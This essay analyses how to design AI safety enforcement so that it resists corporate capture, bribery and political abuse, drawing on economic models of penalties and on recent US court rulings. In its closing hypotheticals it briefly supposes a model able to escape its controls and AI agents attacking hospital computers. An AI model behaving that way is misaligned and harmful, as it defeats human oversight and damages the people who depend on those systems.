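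Sunset reviews make a law or power expire unless the legislature renews it. They give legislators a regular chance to remove clauses that a company obtained for itself, but they also give the company another chance to lobby, and it can end a rule it dislikes by blocking the renewal vote. It is better to let emergency powers expire but keep reporting duties in force, so that a developer can't escape those duties by waiting.

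Other remedies for capture make abusive enforcement easier:

| Power given to the regulator | How it limits capture | How an official could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing thresholds without a new law | Developers can't design models to stay just below a fixed line | Drawing the new line around one disliked company |
| Issuing orders without a prior hearing | Lawyers can't delay action against a dangerous model | Causing heavy losses before a judge sees the evidence |
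| Demanding any record | The agency doesn't depend on what companies choose to share | Burying a critic in demands for documents |
| Choosing which public-interest groups to fund | Companies aren't the only ones with time to comment | Paying allies and leaving out critics |

A legislature can keep much of the benefit by separating these powers. Technical staff could propose a new threshold and publish the list of models it would cover, and someone else could decide whether to adopt it. An agency could restrict a dangerous model immediately but have to defend the order in court within days. It is harder to prevent abuse when a politician with a grudge can fire the agency's leaders at will. An agency that is well protected from the companies it regulates may also be easy for other groups to capture, such as the teachers' unions in Dean Ball's hypothetical.

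## How penalty size affects bribery, lobbying and extortion

The larger the penalties a legislature sets, the more reason a company has to bribe, lobby or threaten the official who could impose them. Larger penalties also let a dishonest official demand more from a company that has done nothing wrong.

### Private harm and state abuse

*The new comparative economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) describes a trade-off between two kinds of loss, "disorder" and "dictatorship". Disorder is the harm that private parties do, including when they bribe or threaten a court to escape punishment. Dictatorship is the harm that the state and its officials do, including when they help favored companies keep out competitors. Corruption can add to either. A company that pays an inspector to overlook a real danger adds to disorder, while an official who invents a rule to collect bribes adds to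 dictatorship.

A society can control businesses through market pressure, private lawsuits, regulation or state ownership. Each gives officials more power than the one before, which reduces the harm done by private parties ("disorder") but increases abuse by officials ("dictatorship"). Djankov and colleagues draw this tradeoff as a curve, the "institutional possibility frontier", which shows the least disorder a society can achieve at each level of dictatorship. The best choice is the point on the curve where the combined loss is smallest. If inspecting AI developers prevented $30 million of harm a year and officials' abuse of the inspections cost $10 million, the inspections would be worth having.

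Nobody can draw this curve for AI, because nobody has measured either loss. But the curve shows only the best a society can do. A badly designed law, such as one with an unnecessarily large penalty, can make both losses larger than they need to be.

### When a penalty is worth bending

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, modeled a company that can obey a rule, pay the penalty or bend the enforcer. Suppose an AI company can take a precaution, such as running its agents on a sealed-off network. The model needs these quantities:

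- SC is the yearly cost of the precaution, here $2 million. S stands for the company's size and C for the cost per unit of business.
- P1 is the yearly chance of a disaster without the precaution, here 2 percent, and P2 is the chance with it, here 1 percent.
- p is the chance that an inspector catches a company that skipped the precaution, here 50 percent.
- F is the penalty.
- X is the subversion cost, meaning what the company must spend on money, influence or threats to bend the enforcer's decision. Here it is $50 million.

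Under strict liability, the company pays F after any disaster, however careful it was. Skipping the precaution costs the company an average of P1 × F a year, and taking it costs SC + P2 × F. The precaution is cheaper only if F is more than SC / (P1 − P2), which is $2 million divided by 1 percent, or $200 million.

Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if a disaster happens and it had skipped the precaution. Taking the precaution removes the whole penalty, so F only has to exceed SC / P1, or $100 million. An inspector can fine the company for skipping the precaution even if nothing goes wrong. Because getting caught is much more likely than a disaster, a fine just above SC / p, or $4 million, is enough.

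| Rule | Smallest penalty that works | Worth bending for $50 million? | Most that a false penalty with even odds could extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $200 million | Yes | $100 million |
| Negligence | $100 million | Yes | $50 million |
| Inspection | $4 million | No | $2 million |

After a disaster, the company would rather spend $50 million on delay, political pressure or bribes than pay $200 million. Knowing this, it expects a disaster to cost it $50 million. The precaution then saves it 1 percent of $50 million, or $500,000 a year, which is less than the precaution's $2 million cost. Inspection works because nobody would spend $50 million to escape a $4 million fine.

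The result depends on when the company pays. Glaeser and Shleifer assume for simplicity that it buys influence before anything goes wrong, yet they compare the price with the full penalty. A company that had to spend $50 million upfront every year would not do so, because a $200 million penalty costs it an average of only $4 million a year. The example therefore fits a company that buys influence after the disaster. It could also fit one that buys lasting influence, since a single $50 million payment with permanent effect would pay for itself in about 13 years, ignoring interest.

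If corrupting the enforcer cost more than $200 million, all three rules would work. Liability would then have an advantage over inspection, because inspectors make every company take the precaution, even those it doesn't make safer. If it made half the companies no safer, inspection would be worth its cost only if a disaster did more than $400 million of damage.

If improperly influencing the enforcer cost less than $4 million, none of the rules would work, and Glaeser and Shleifer recommend having no rules in that case. An enforcer too weak to control powerful companies can still extort money from small ones. In 1992 Russia set up an anti-monopoly commission that could not control large enterprises. It made lists of small firms, such as bakeries, that might abuse their local market power, and the owners often had to pay bribes to get off the lists.

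Company size also matters because the cost of influencing an official need not grow with the company. For a company 20 times larger, the precaution might cost $40 million. The inspection fine would then have to be $80 million, so the company would gain by spending $50 million to avoid it.

Glaeser and Shleifer use this reasoning to explain why the United States turned from lawsuits to regulation between 1887 and 1917, after railroads and industrial companies had grown powerful enough to overwhelm the courts. They cite an estimate that families of workers killed in accidents received an average of eight months' pay, and that about 40 percent received nothing. These low payments are consistent with companies improperly influencing the courts, but judges may also have sincerely believed in legal rules that favored employers.

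*Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, a reply to this theory, fairly argues that both courts and regulators can be improperly influenced and that neither is always better. The worked example assumes that influencing a judge or an inspector would cost the same $50 million. If $1 million were enough to win over an inspector who saw the company's staff every week, the company would gain by doing so even to avoid the $4 million fine.

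### What a false accusation is worth

An official can also threaten to falsely accuse a company that did take the precaution. If the accusation has an even chance of succeeding, a company that cares only about money would pay up to half the penalty to avoid it, which is $100 million under strict liability and $2 million under inspection. Instead of paying cash, a company might agree to a contract term or make its chatbot stop criticizing a minister.

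Smaller fines reduce how much an official can extort at one time, but they may not reduce the total as much, because the official may be able to threaten them more often. For example, a disaster that an official could blame on the company might happen once in 50 years and allow a single demand of up to $100 million. An inspector who could allege a skipped precaution every year, and demand up to $2 million each time, could extract the same total over those 50 years. The smaller fine is still safer, because a company can refuse a $2 million demand and fight the accusation in court, and an inspector who makes 50 false accusations is more likely to get caught than an official who makes one.

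Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, set out the general rule that an innocent party will pay an extorting official at most (1 − q) × f, where f is the fine and q is the chance that the authorities discover the accusation was false and return the money. A better appeals process raises q. If it cut the chance of a false $200 million penalty standing from one in two to one in ten, the most an official could extract under strict liability would fall from $100 million to $20 million. This would not weaken honest enforcement, provided that the appeals judges still upheld genuine penalties.

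The threat also has to be credible, which means the expected reward for a successful accusation must be larger than the expected punishment for a false one. If the accusation has even odds of succeeding, an official who could gain a $20,000 bonus but risks a $50,000 fine is bluffing. This protection is weaker when the official has a political motive, since someone who wants to hurt a critic may gain from the accusation even if a court later dismisses it.

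Extortion also makes companies less careful. Suppose an official extracts $2 million from careful companies in one year out of ten, an average of $200,000 a year. This raises the cost of being careful to $2.2 million a year, while skipping the precaution costs $2 million a year in expected fines, so the company skips it. The fine would have to rise to about $4.4 million to restore the incentive to be careful. In Polinsky and Shavell's own numerical example, bribery and extortion together cut the deterrent effect of a fine by about half.

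### Punishments and rewards for officials

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the state should punish officials for framing innocent people but not for extorting money from them. In their model, an official who can't extort money from an innocent person will frame them instead, which costs the victim more. They accept that this conclusion could change if framing took effort, or if some officials who demanded money were bluffing.

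The conclusion applies poorly to abusive enforcement, where the official may want silence more than money. A private threat leaves little for a court to review. A formal accusation harms the company more, but it creates a record that a judge can examine and that other companies can compare with their own treatment. Pushing an official from threats to formal action may therefore help the public even when it hurts the company.

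An official who earns a large reward for reporting a violation has less reason to take a bribe to ignore it, but more reason to invent one. In one version of the Polinsky and Shavell example, with a $10,000 fine, the best reward is $638. That is low enough to stop framing, but guilty people still pay bribes of $7,546. In another version, where officials bargain less hard and have fewer chances to frame anyone, the best reward is $9,600. This stops bribery, but innocent people pay $9,386 in extortion.

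In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the cost of subverting enforcement depends on how much the enforcer gains by enforcing the law, so they favor regulators whose careers depend on finding violations. An AI agency that kept part of the fines it collected would be harder to bribe, but its staff would also profit from weak cases. Rewarding accurate decisions, including decisions to clear a company, would be safer, but accuracy is much harder to measure.

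### Why the models disagree about large fines

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the best fine is the largest one the offender can pay, because the government can then inspect less often and save money without weakening deterrence. Glaeser and Shleifer think companies would defeat such a scheme, because they have the most to gain from influencing penalties that are rare and very large.

The disagreement comes from different assumptions about the price of corruption. Polinsky and Shavell assume a bribe is a share of the fine. If officials can get 70 percent, a guilty company facing a $200 million penalty pays $140 million, and doubling the penalty doubles the bribe, so a larger fine still deters. Glaeser and Shleifer assume the cost of corrupting the enforcer is fixed. If it is $50 million whether the penalty is $200 million or $2 billion, raising the penalty further adds no deterrence.

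It makes sense to assume that a bribe rises with the fine when an official and a company bargain in private. A fixed cost of influence better fits lobbying, hiring lawyers and political pressure, and Glaeser and Shleifer say their model describes intimidation and legal tactics better than bribes. AI companies' known efforts to influence the rules have mostly involved lobbying and campaign money, so a fixed cost is probably more realistic.

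Polinsky and Shavell also treat an extortion payment as a transfer of money that harms society only by weakening deterrence. This leaves out the lawful criticism a company gives up to keep an official happy. Counting that loss favors a smaller fine than their model recommends. They acknowledge that the best fine may be much lower if people dislike risk.

### Dividing the enforcer's power

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting tasks and monitoring among several regulators can protect against capture, because each regulator has less discretion to trade away. This result holds even if the regulators are dishonest, but it depends on particular assumptions about the secret deals they offer companies.

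In a related model, *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) finds that dividing regulation between two regulators reduces the profit a company makes from its private information, but also makes the outcome less efficient.

It also matters how the law divides the power. Suppose two offices each cost $50 million to bend, and each has an independent, even chance of making its part of a false case succeed:

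| Who can impose the penalty | Cost of bending the decision | Most a false $200 million penalty could extract | Most a false $4 million fine could extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| One office | $50 million | $100 million | $2 million |
| Two offices, and both must agree | $50 million | $50 million | $1 million |
| Two offices, and either can act alone | $100 million | $150 million | $3 million |

Requiring two offices to agree on a penalty protects innocent companies, but a guilty company can escape by capturing just one of them. Letting either office act alone doubles the price of capture, but it also means that either official can threaten a company with a false penalty. Smaller fines reduce the harm from false penalties under every arrangement, so they make it safer for a legislature worried about capture to let the offices act separately.

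### Giving a public-interest group the regulator's information

A regulator and a company that deal with each other for years can learn to cooperate, which often makes enforcement cheaper and better, but it also makes corruption easier. Rotating the regulator's staff and limiting their discretion reduce corruption but make cooperation harder. In *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) propose adding a public-interest group that would see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to bring a case.

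Winning over the regulator would then no longer be enough for the company, because the group could expose the deal or sue. In the worked example, the company would have to spend $50 million on the regulator plus whatever it took to win over the group. If a $1 million donation was enough, the group would add little protection. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want groups to compete for the role, so that a rival can replace one that has grown too close to the company.

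An overzealous group poses a different danger, because it might reject a sensible compromise or sue a careful company out of opposition to all AI. If it could win a false case half the time, it would have the same bargaining power as a dishonest official. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves conclude that some forms of capture are desirable, so a group that attacked all cooperation between a regulator and a company could do harm.

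Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, give watchdog groups a narrower role. The groups can use a hearing to change a rule proposed by a regulator that may sympathize with the industry. The benefit depends on how effective the groups are. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the subtle ways interest groups influence regulation, and expresses doubt that their proposals would make regulation serve the public better.

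For AI, access to the regulator's information is the most useful part of the proposal. Even without the power to impose penalties, a group that could read the files might notice that the regulator had ignored a serious violation, or had fined one company for something it tolerated in another. Because some files would help attackers, the group would need secure access and should face penalties for leaks.

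### What the models leave out for AI

The worked example assumes that everyone knows the precaution cuts the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent. Nobody has such figures for advanced AI, so an inspector might force companies to spend $2 million on something useless while missing the real danger. Liability leaves the choice of precaution to the company, which usually knows more about its own models than an inspector does. That is a good reason to keep some liability alongside inspections. Glaeser and Shleifer's later version of the model, published in 2003, includes a combination of the two.

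Inspectors may also struggle to tell whether an AI company has complied. They can easily check whether it has published a safety plan or disconnected a test from the internet, but checking whether a model is safe is much harder. If inspectors caught only 4 percent of violations instead of half, the fine would have to be $50 million, and inspection would lose its advantage.

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study a regulator that sees only a sample of a model's outputs. They prove that incentives can keep every violator out and every compliant company in only if any random mixture of failing models also fails. Many checklists don't meet this condition. Suppose a rule requires an average score above 60 on each of two safety tests. One model scores 90 and 40, and another scores 40 and 90, so both fail. A company that sends half its users to each model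 averages 65 on both tests and passes without making either model safer. The proof assumes that companies respond rationally to expected profits.

Penalties after a disaster, like ordinary damages, are limited by what the company can pay. If a company has $80 million in assets, a $200 million penalty deters it no more than an $80 million penalty would. This strengthens the case for inspecting precautions beforehand.

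Money may not be the main motive, either. The founders of an AI company may care more about being first than about a fine, or may sincerely believe that a delay would let a more dangerous competitor win. An official may want revenge or a promotion. The models can include such motives as dollar values, but nobody can observe those values well enough to base a fine on them.

The case for smaller penalties still holds despite these problems where a precaution is cheap and easy to check. The fine should depend on how much the company saves by skipping the precaution and how likely it is to get caught, rather than on the damage a disaster might do. More frequent inspections also allow smaller fines. If inspectors caught every violation, the fine in the example could fall from $4 million to just over $2 million, which would roughly halve both what a company gains by bribing an inspector and the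 most anyone could extort with a false accusation.

A fine can also be too small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and an even chance of paying that is cheaper for the company in the example than spending $2 million on the precaution. The fine would deter the company only if skipping the precaution counted as several violations. A fine that repeats until the company complies would help, since it stays small for a company that fixes the problem quickly.

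Very rich companies are harder to deter because their costliest precaution may be delaying a release. If a month's delay cost a developer $200 million and inspectors caught half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $400 million to deter the developer from skipping the precaution. With a fine that large, the developer would have good reason to spend $50 million on bribes or lobbying to avoid it, and an inspector could extort $200 million by threatening a false accusation. Changing the size of the fine can't both deter violations and remove these incentives, so the law also has to make the enforcer harder to corrupt or improperly influence and false penalties easier to overturn.

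## Who should hold the power to enforce

Congress used to protect regulators from political pressure by making their leaders hard to fire. For example, a president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down that protection, and an AI safety agency with similar powers probably couldn't have it either.

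Someone who can't fire an enforcer's staff may still be able to control it by overruling its decisions or cutting off its money, so a law that blocks only one of these routes leaves the others open.

### Why presidents can now fire most regulators

In March 2025 President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without accusing her of any misconduct. The removal letter called her service "inconsistent with [the] Administration's priorities", according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). A 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, supported her, and a lower court ordered the government to reinstate her.

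In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled the precedent by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one person, the president, so anyone who uses part of it must answer to the president, who must be able to remove them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues in federal court. An agency that fined AI developers would do at least one of those things.

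The democratic case for the ruling is that voters can punish a president for a bad regulator, but they can't remove a commissioner. A president can also fire a commissioner who has grown too close to an industry, but can use the same power to fire one who refuses to investigate a critic.

The dissenting justices warned that the heads of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Chemical Safety Board could also lose their protection from removal, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). Both are obvious models for an AI agency, since the nuclear commission licenses a dangerous technology and the chemical board investigates accidents.

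The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to keep the removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump had tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office, which she denies. The Court left her in office while she challenges the removal, because the president had not given her notice and a chance to respond. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court found the protection constitutional because the Federal Reserve follows in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which also operated at a distance from politics.

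The exception in *Cook* depends on the history of central banking since the 1790s, so it is little help to an agency that tests AI models. Giving that job to the Federal Reserve probably wouldn't work either. But *Cook* contains a good test for pretext. The Court asked whether the stated cause really shows that an official is unfit, or whether the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement. State legislatures, which *Slaughter* doesn't bind, could write that test into their own laws.

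### What Congress can still do

Congress still designs federal agencies. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress can split their powers, set procedures, and require a minimum number of members or a supermajority vote before an agency acts. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that taking powers away from existing agencies may require a veto-proof majority, because presidents will want to keep those powers. Congress would therefore find it easier to write limits into a new AI law than to add them later.

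US workplace safety law already separates investigating from deciding. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration inspects employers and proposes penalties, and a separate three-member commission hears employers' challenges. In April 2023, the commission fell below the number of members it needs to act, and cases awaiting its review piled up.

Quorum rules are now easier to exploit because a president can fire the members an agency needs for a quorum. After Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had too few members to decide cases for most of the year. A president could disable a safety agency the same way to protect a friendly AI company.

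Requiring a court order is a stronger safeguard because presidents can't fire federal judges, who have life tenure. An agency could still test models and bring cases, but it couldn't shut a model down until a judge agreed. Judges may defer too much, as the D.C. Circuit arguably did over Anthropic, so the law should say what they must check. Fixed criteria help because a judge can compare a model's test result with a threshold in a statute, but can do much less with a phrase like "threat to national security".

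Congress can also restrict how agencies spend their money. Since December 2014, its spending laws have barred the Justice Department from using funds to interfere with states' medical marijuana laws. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), a federal appeals court let defendants who had followed their state's law use that ban to block their prosecutions. A similar clause could bar an AI agency from using funds to penalize a chatbot's political answers, though Congress would have to keep renewing it.

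Giving an agency its own income is less reliable. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, which makes it harder for Congress to cut off its funding. But in February 2025 its acting director, whom the president had chosen, declined to request the next payment.

An expiry date is a weak limit on a power if the official who holds the power can also renew it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president extends it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have kept extending it for more than 45 years.

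### When a jury must decide

*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) moved some decisions from agencies to juries. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors. It tried the case before its own administrative law judge and imposed a $300,000 penalty on Jarkesy and his firm. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that they had a right to a jury under the Seventh Amendment, because the SEC sought a civil penalty on a claim very similar to fraud claims, which juries have traditionally decided.

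A charge that an AI developer lied about a model's risks would also look like fraud, so a federal agency seeking a penalty would probably have to convince a jury. A charge of missing a reporting deadline is less like a traditional lawsuit. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court let the government impose workplace safety penalties without a jury, and *Jarkesy* left that ruling in place.

Agencies' own judges can look biased. *The Wall Street Journal* found that the SEC won against 90 percent of defendants before its in-house judges from October 2010 to March 2015, compared with 69 percent in federal court. However, the SEC chose where to bring each case. Urska Velikonja's *Are the SEC's Administrative Law Judges Biased?* (2017) found no robust link between the forum and the outcome.

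Jurors don't depend on politicians for their jobs, which makes them a useful check on a vengeful agency. But jury trials are slow and expensive, and few jurors will know much about AI, so a small developer might settle instead.

The Seventh Amendment doesn't apply in state courts. The California Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury when the state seeks penalties under its Unfair Competition Law. In state court, a judge would therefore decide that claim against OpenAI.

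### How much politics affects enforcement

In *The Selective Enforcement of Government Regulation*, Huseyin Gulen and Brett Myers compared facilities covered by the Clean Water Act across states. Regulators were less likely to find violations in battleground states, which can decide a presidential election. The president can fire the head of the Environmental Protection Agency at will, so the agency may have gone easy on employers where the president needed votes.

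The leniency could have other explanations. Battleground states may have different industries, and governors could be responsible for some of the leniency because state agencies do much of the enforcement under the Act. But *The Political Economy of the IRS* (Young, Reksulak and Shughart, 2001) found a similar pattern in tax enforcement, with lower audit rates in districts that mattered to the president's reelection. Both results support keeping enforcers at a distance from the president, though they are evidence of favors, not of revenge against critics.

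Research on the SEC gives less reason to rely on protection from dismissal. Courts had long assumed that a president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. Even so, *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that companies with long-standing political connections were less likely to face SEC action and paid smaller penalties when they did. Donations to politicians who were well placed to pressure the commission were the most effective.

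*Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection* (Frank Yu and Xiaoyun Yu, 2011) compared companies that lobbied with companies that didn't. Those that lobbied were 38 percent less likely to have a fraud detected by regulators, and evaded detection 117 days longer on average. Lobbying may not have caused the whole difference, because companies that lobby may also be better at hiding fraud or have better lawyers.

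If political pressure did cause some of it, protecting commissioners from the president didn't protect them from Congress, which sets the SEC's budget and can summon its chair to hearings. The evidence that politics affects enforcement is therefore stronger than the evidence that job security prevents such influence.

### The powers of the Super Intelligence Force

New federal arrangements put AI enforcement close to the White House. On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal work on AI and reports to him and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

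*Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) noted the next day that Trump did not say what powers the force would have. At its first official meeting, on October 15, the force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

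The force itself could not fine developers or license models without a statute authorizing it, but some of its leaders already have considerable power in their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC, which can investigate and sue companies, and after *Slaughter* the president can fire him at will. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and signed the memorandum against it, will build a system for AI companies to report breaches and other problems.

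The force's leaders also warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated, Stan reports. A company can't appeal a warning like that but may be afraid to ignore it.

The Justice Department's separate Super Intelligence Task Force can use the department's power to bring cases. It coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the department's main link to the White House force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it will also absorb the unit that challenges state AI laws in court. The same office could therefore prosecute a developer and sue a state that was trying to regulate that developer. This concentrates power instead of dividing it, though it isn't evidence of misuse.

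On December 3 the US Department of Justice announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge AI companies' compliance programs. Its announcement, *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026), quotes an official who said the guidance should provide "predictability". Published criteria make it easier to notice when prosecutors treat similar companies differently, but only if the department also explains its decisions.

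### Enforcers outside the federal government

| Enforcer | Who can dismiss it | Who can overrule it | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of a federal agency | The president, at will | Federal courts; the president can apply pressure | Usually Congress |
| California's attorney general | Voters, or the legislature by impeachment | State courts, and federal courts on federal questions | The state |
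| EU AI Office | The European Commission, which the European Parliament can remove as a whole | The commissioners and the EU's courts | The EU budget |
| National data protection authority in the EU | The government, but only for serious misconduct or loss of eligibility | National courts, and a European board in cross-border cases | The national budget |
| Licensed private verifier | The office that licenses it; clients can also leave | The licensing office and the courts | The developers it checks |

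Forty-three US states elect their attorneys general. A company that wins over one of them still faces the others, which makes capture harder. But a hostile attorney general can open an investigation without the others' agreement. After Media Matters reported on X's advertising, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, demanded the group's records, as the FTC later did. In May 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking Paxton's demand as likely retaliation.

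Elections may also make officials harsher. In *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon studied 22,095 criminal cases in Pennsylvania and found that judges gave longer sentences as their reelection approached. They attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of prison time to this effect, or roughly 30 to 45 days per case. An attorney general has different duties from a judge, but one running for governor has a similar reason to look tough on a famous AI company.

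Money can add to this incentive. California reserves the money from Unfair Competition Law penalties for enforcing consumer protection laws, so a large award against OpenAI could help pay for future cases. Sending penalties to the state's general budget would remove that financial incentive but make enforcement more dependent on the legislature.

In the EU, the commissioners can overrule the AI Office's staff. They also handle trade, which gives foreign governments a way to apply pressure. In September 2025, Reuters reported that the Commission had delayed an antitrust fine against Google after its trade commissioner objected. The Commission still fined Google €2.95 billion a few days later. The AI Act gives companies a hearing before a fine and lets the EU's highest court cancel, reduce or increase it. These safeguards protect companies well against vindictive fines, but they do little to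 stop the Commission from quietly dropping a case.

Independent national authorities avoid some of that political pressure. EU data protection law lets governments dismiss the heads of data protection authorities only for serious misconduct or if they no longer qualify for the job. Hungary got around this at the start of 2012 by replacing its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority, more than two years before the commissioner's term was due to end. The EU's highest court ruled this unlawful in 2014. The AI Act tells national authorities to act independently but doesn't give their heads the same explicit job protection, and it leaves enforcement for general-purpose models to the Commission.

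Independence doesn't guarantee strict enforcement, either. Ireland's data protection authority proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million for failing to explain properly how it used people's data. Other national authorities objected, and a European board on which they all sit made Ireland reconsider. In 2021, Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million. In this case, letting a second body overrule a lenient decision helped more than the regulators' job security did.

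Dean Ball has proposed licensed private verifiers, which would take routine checks away from politicians. Under SB 813, a 2025 California bill, the attorney general would approve the verifiers. A developer could switch verifiers to escape a hostile one, but also to find a lenient one.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how serious that problem can be. Factories there normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In one group, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

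The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. But the results are strong evidence against letting developers choose and pay their own verifiers. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the licensing office could assign verifiers by lottery, excluding any with a conflict of interest. Illinois could use the same arrangement for its yearly audits.

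### Testing a divided design

Suppose Congress created an inspectorate to test AI models and demand records, and a separate board to impose fines under criteria set by law. Only a court could order a company to shut a model down. In an emergency, the board could suspend a model for seven days, and only a judge could renew the suspension.

Suppose the head of the inspectorate wants a job at a large developer and hides test results showing that the developer's model can escape its controls, so the board and the court never see them. Dividing the power makes this abuse easier, because the developer needs to win over only one body.

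The law could require the inspectorate to send every dangerous test result straight to the board, so that the inspectorate's head would have to falsify the results to protect the company. The law could also let the board order an investigation itself. But if the president is the developer's friend, he can fire the leaders of both bodies. State attorneys general would then be the main check inside the United States, which is a good reason for Congress to leave them some power over AI companies.

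A vengeful president would face different obstacles. Suppose he wants to punish a developer because its chatbot criticized his tariffs. He fires one head of the inspectorate after another until he finds one willing to open a case, then fills the board with allies, who suspend the model. After seven days the government has to convince a judge to renew the suspension, and the judge refuses because the model scored below the law's danger threshold.

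If the model earned $10 million a day, a seven-day suspension would cost the company $70 million. That is a large loss for a company that did nothing wrong, but an open-ended order could cost far more. Anthropic waited 200 days for the D.C. Circuit's ruling, and a suspension of that length would cost this company $2 billion. The law should also forbid a second emergency order based on the same facts, or the board could keep renewing the suspension.

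The judge needs to hear from the company. The US court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance usually hears only the government, and it rejected 11 of about 34,000 applications from 1979 to 2012. The rejection rate may be low because the government prepared its applications carefully, but a judge who hears only one side has little chance of spotting a pretext.

### What the safeguards cost in an emergency

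Suppose instead that the danger is real, and a company's AI agents are attacking hospital computers and causing $20 million of damage a day. A single regulator might stop the model in six hours. Without an emergency power, the divided system might need three days to investigate, two for the board to decide and 17 for a court to rule, which is how long Judge Lin took to rule on Anthropic's request for a preliminary injunction.

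| Arrangement | Time to stop the model | Damage in a real emergency | Longest a false order could last without a judge's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator with open-ended power | 6 hours | $5 million | No limit |
| Divided power, no emergency orders | 22 days | $440 million | No order possible |
| Divided power with seven-day emergency orders | 12 hours | $10 million | 7 days |

These figures are invented, and a court might move much faster if the danger were obvious, since federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, even before hearing from the other side. Still, the emergency power recovers nearly all the lost speed. Compared with a single regulator, it allows an extra $5 million of damage in the real emergency but caps the loss from a false order at $70 million.

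Six extra hours could matter far more if people were dying. In such emergencies, the law could let one duty officer at the inspectorate pause a model for 24 hours while the board meets. A mistaken pause would cost the company in the example $10 million.

None of these arrangements helps if nobody notices the danger in time, as happened at OpenAI during the attack on Hugging Face. An emergency order also can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.
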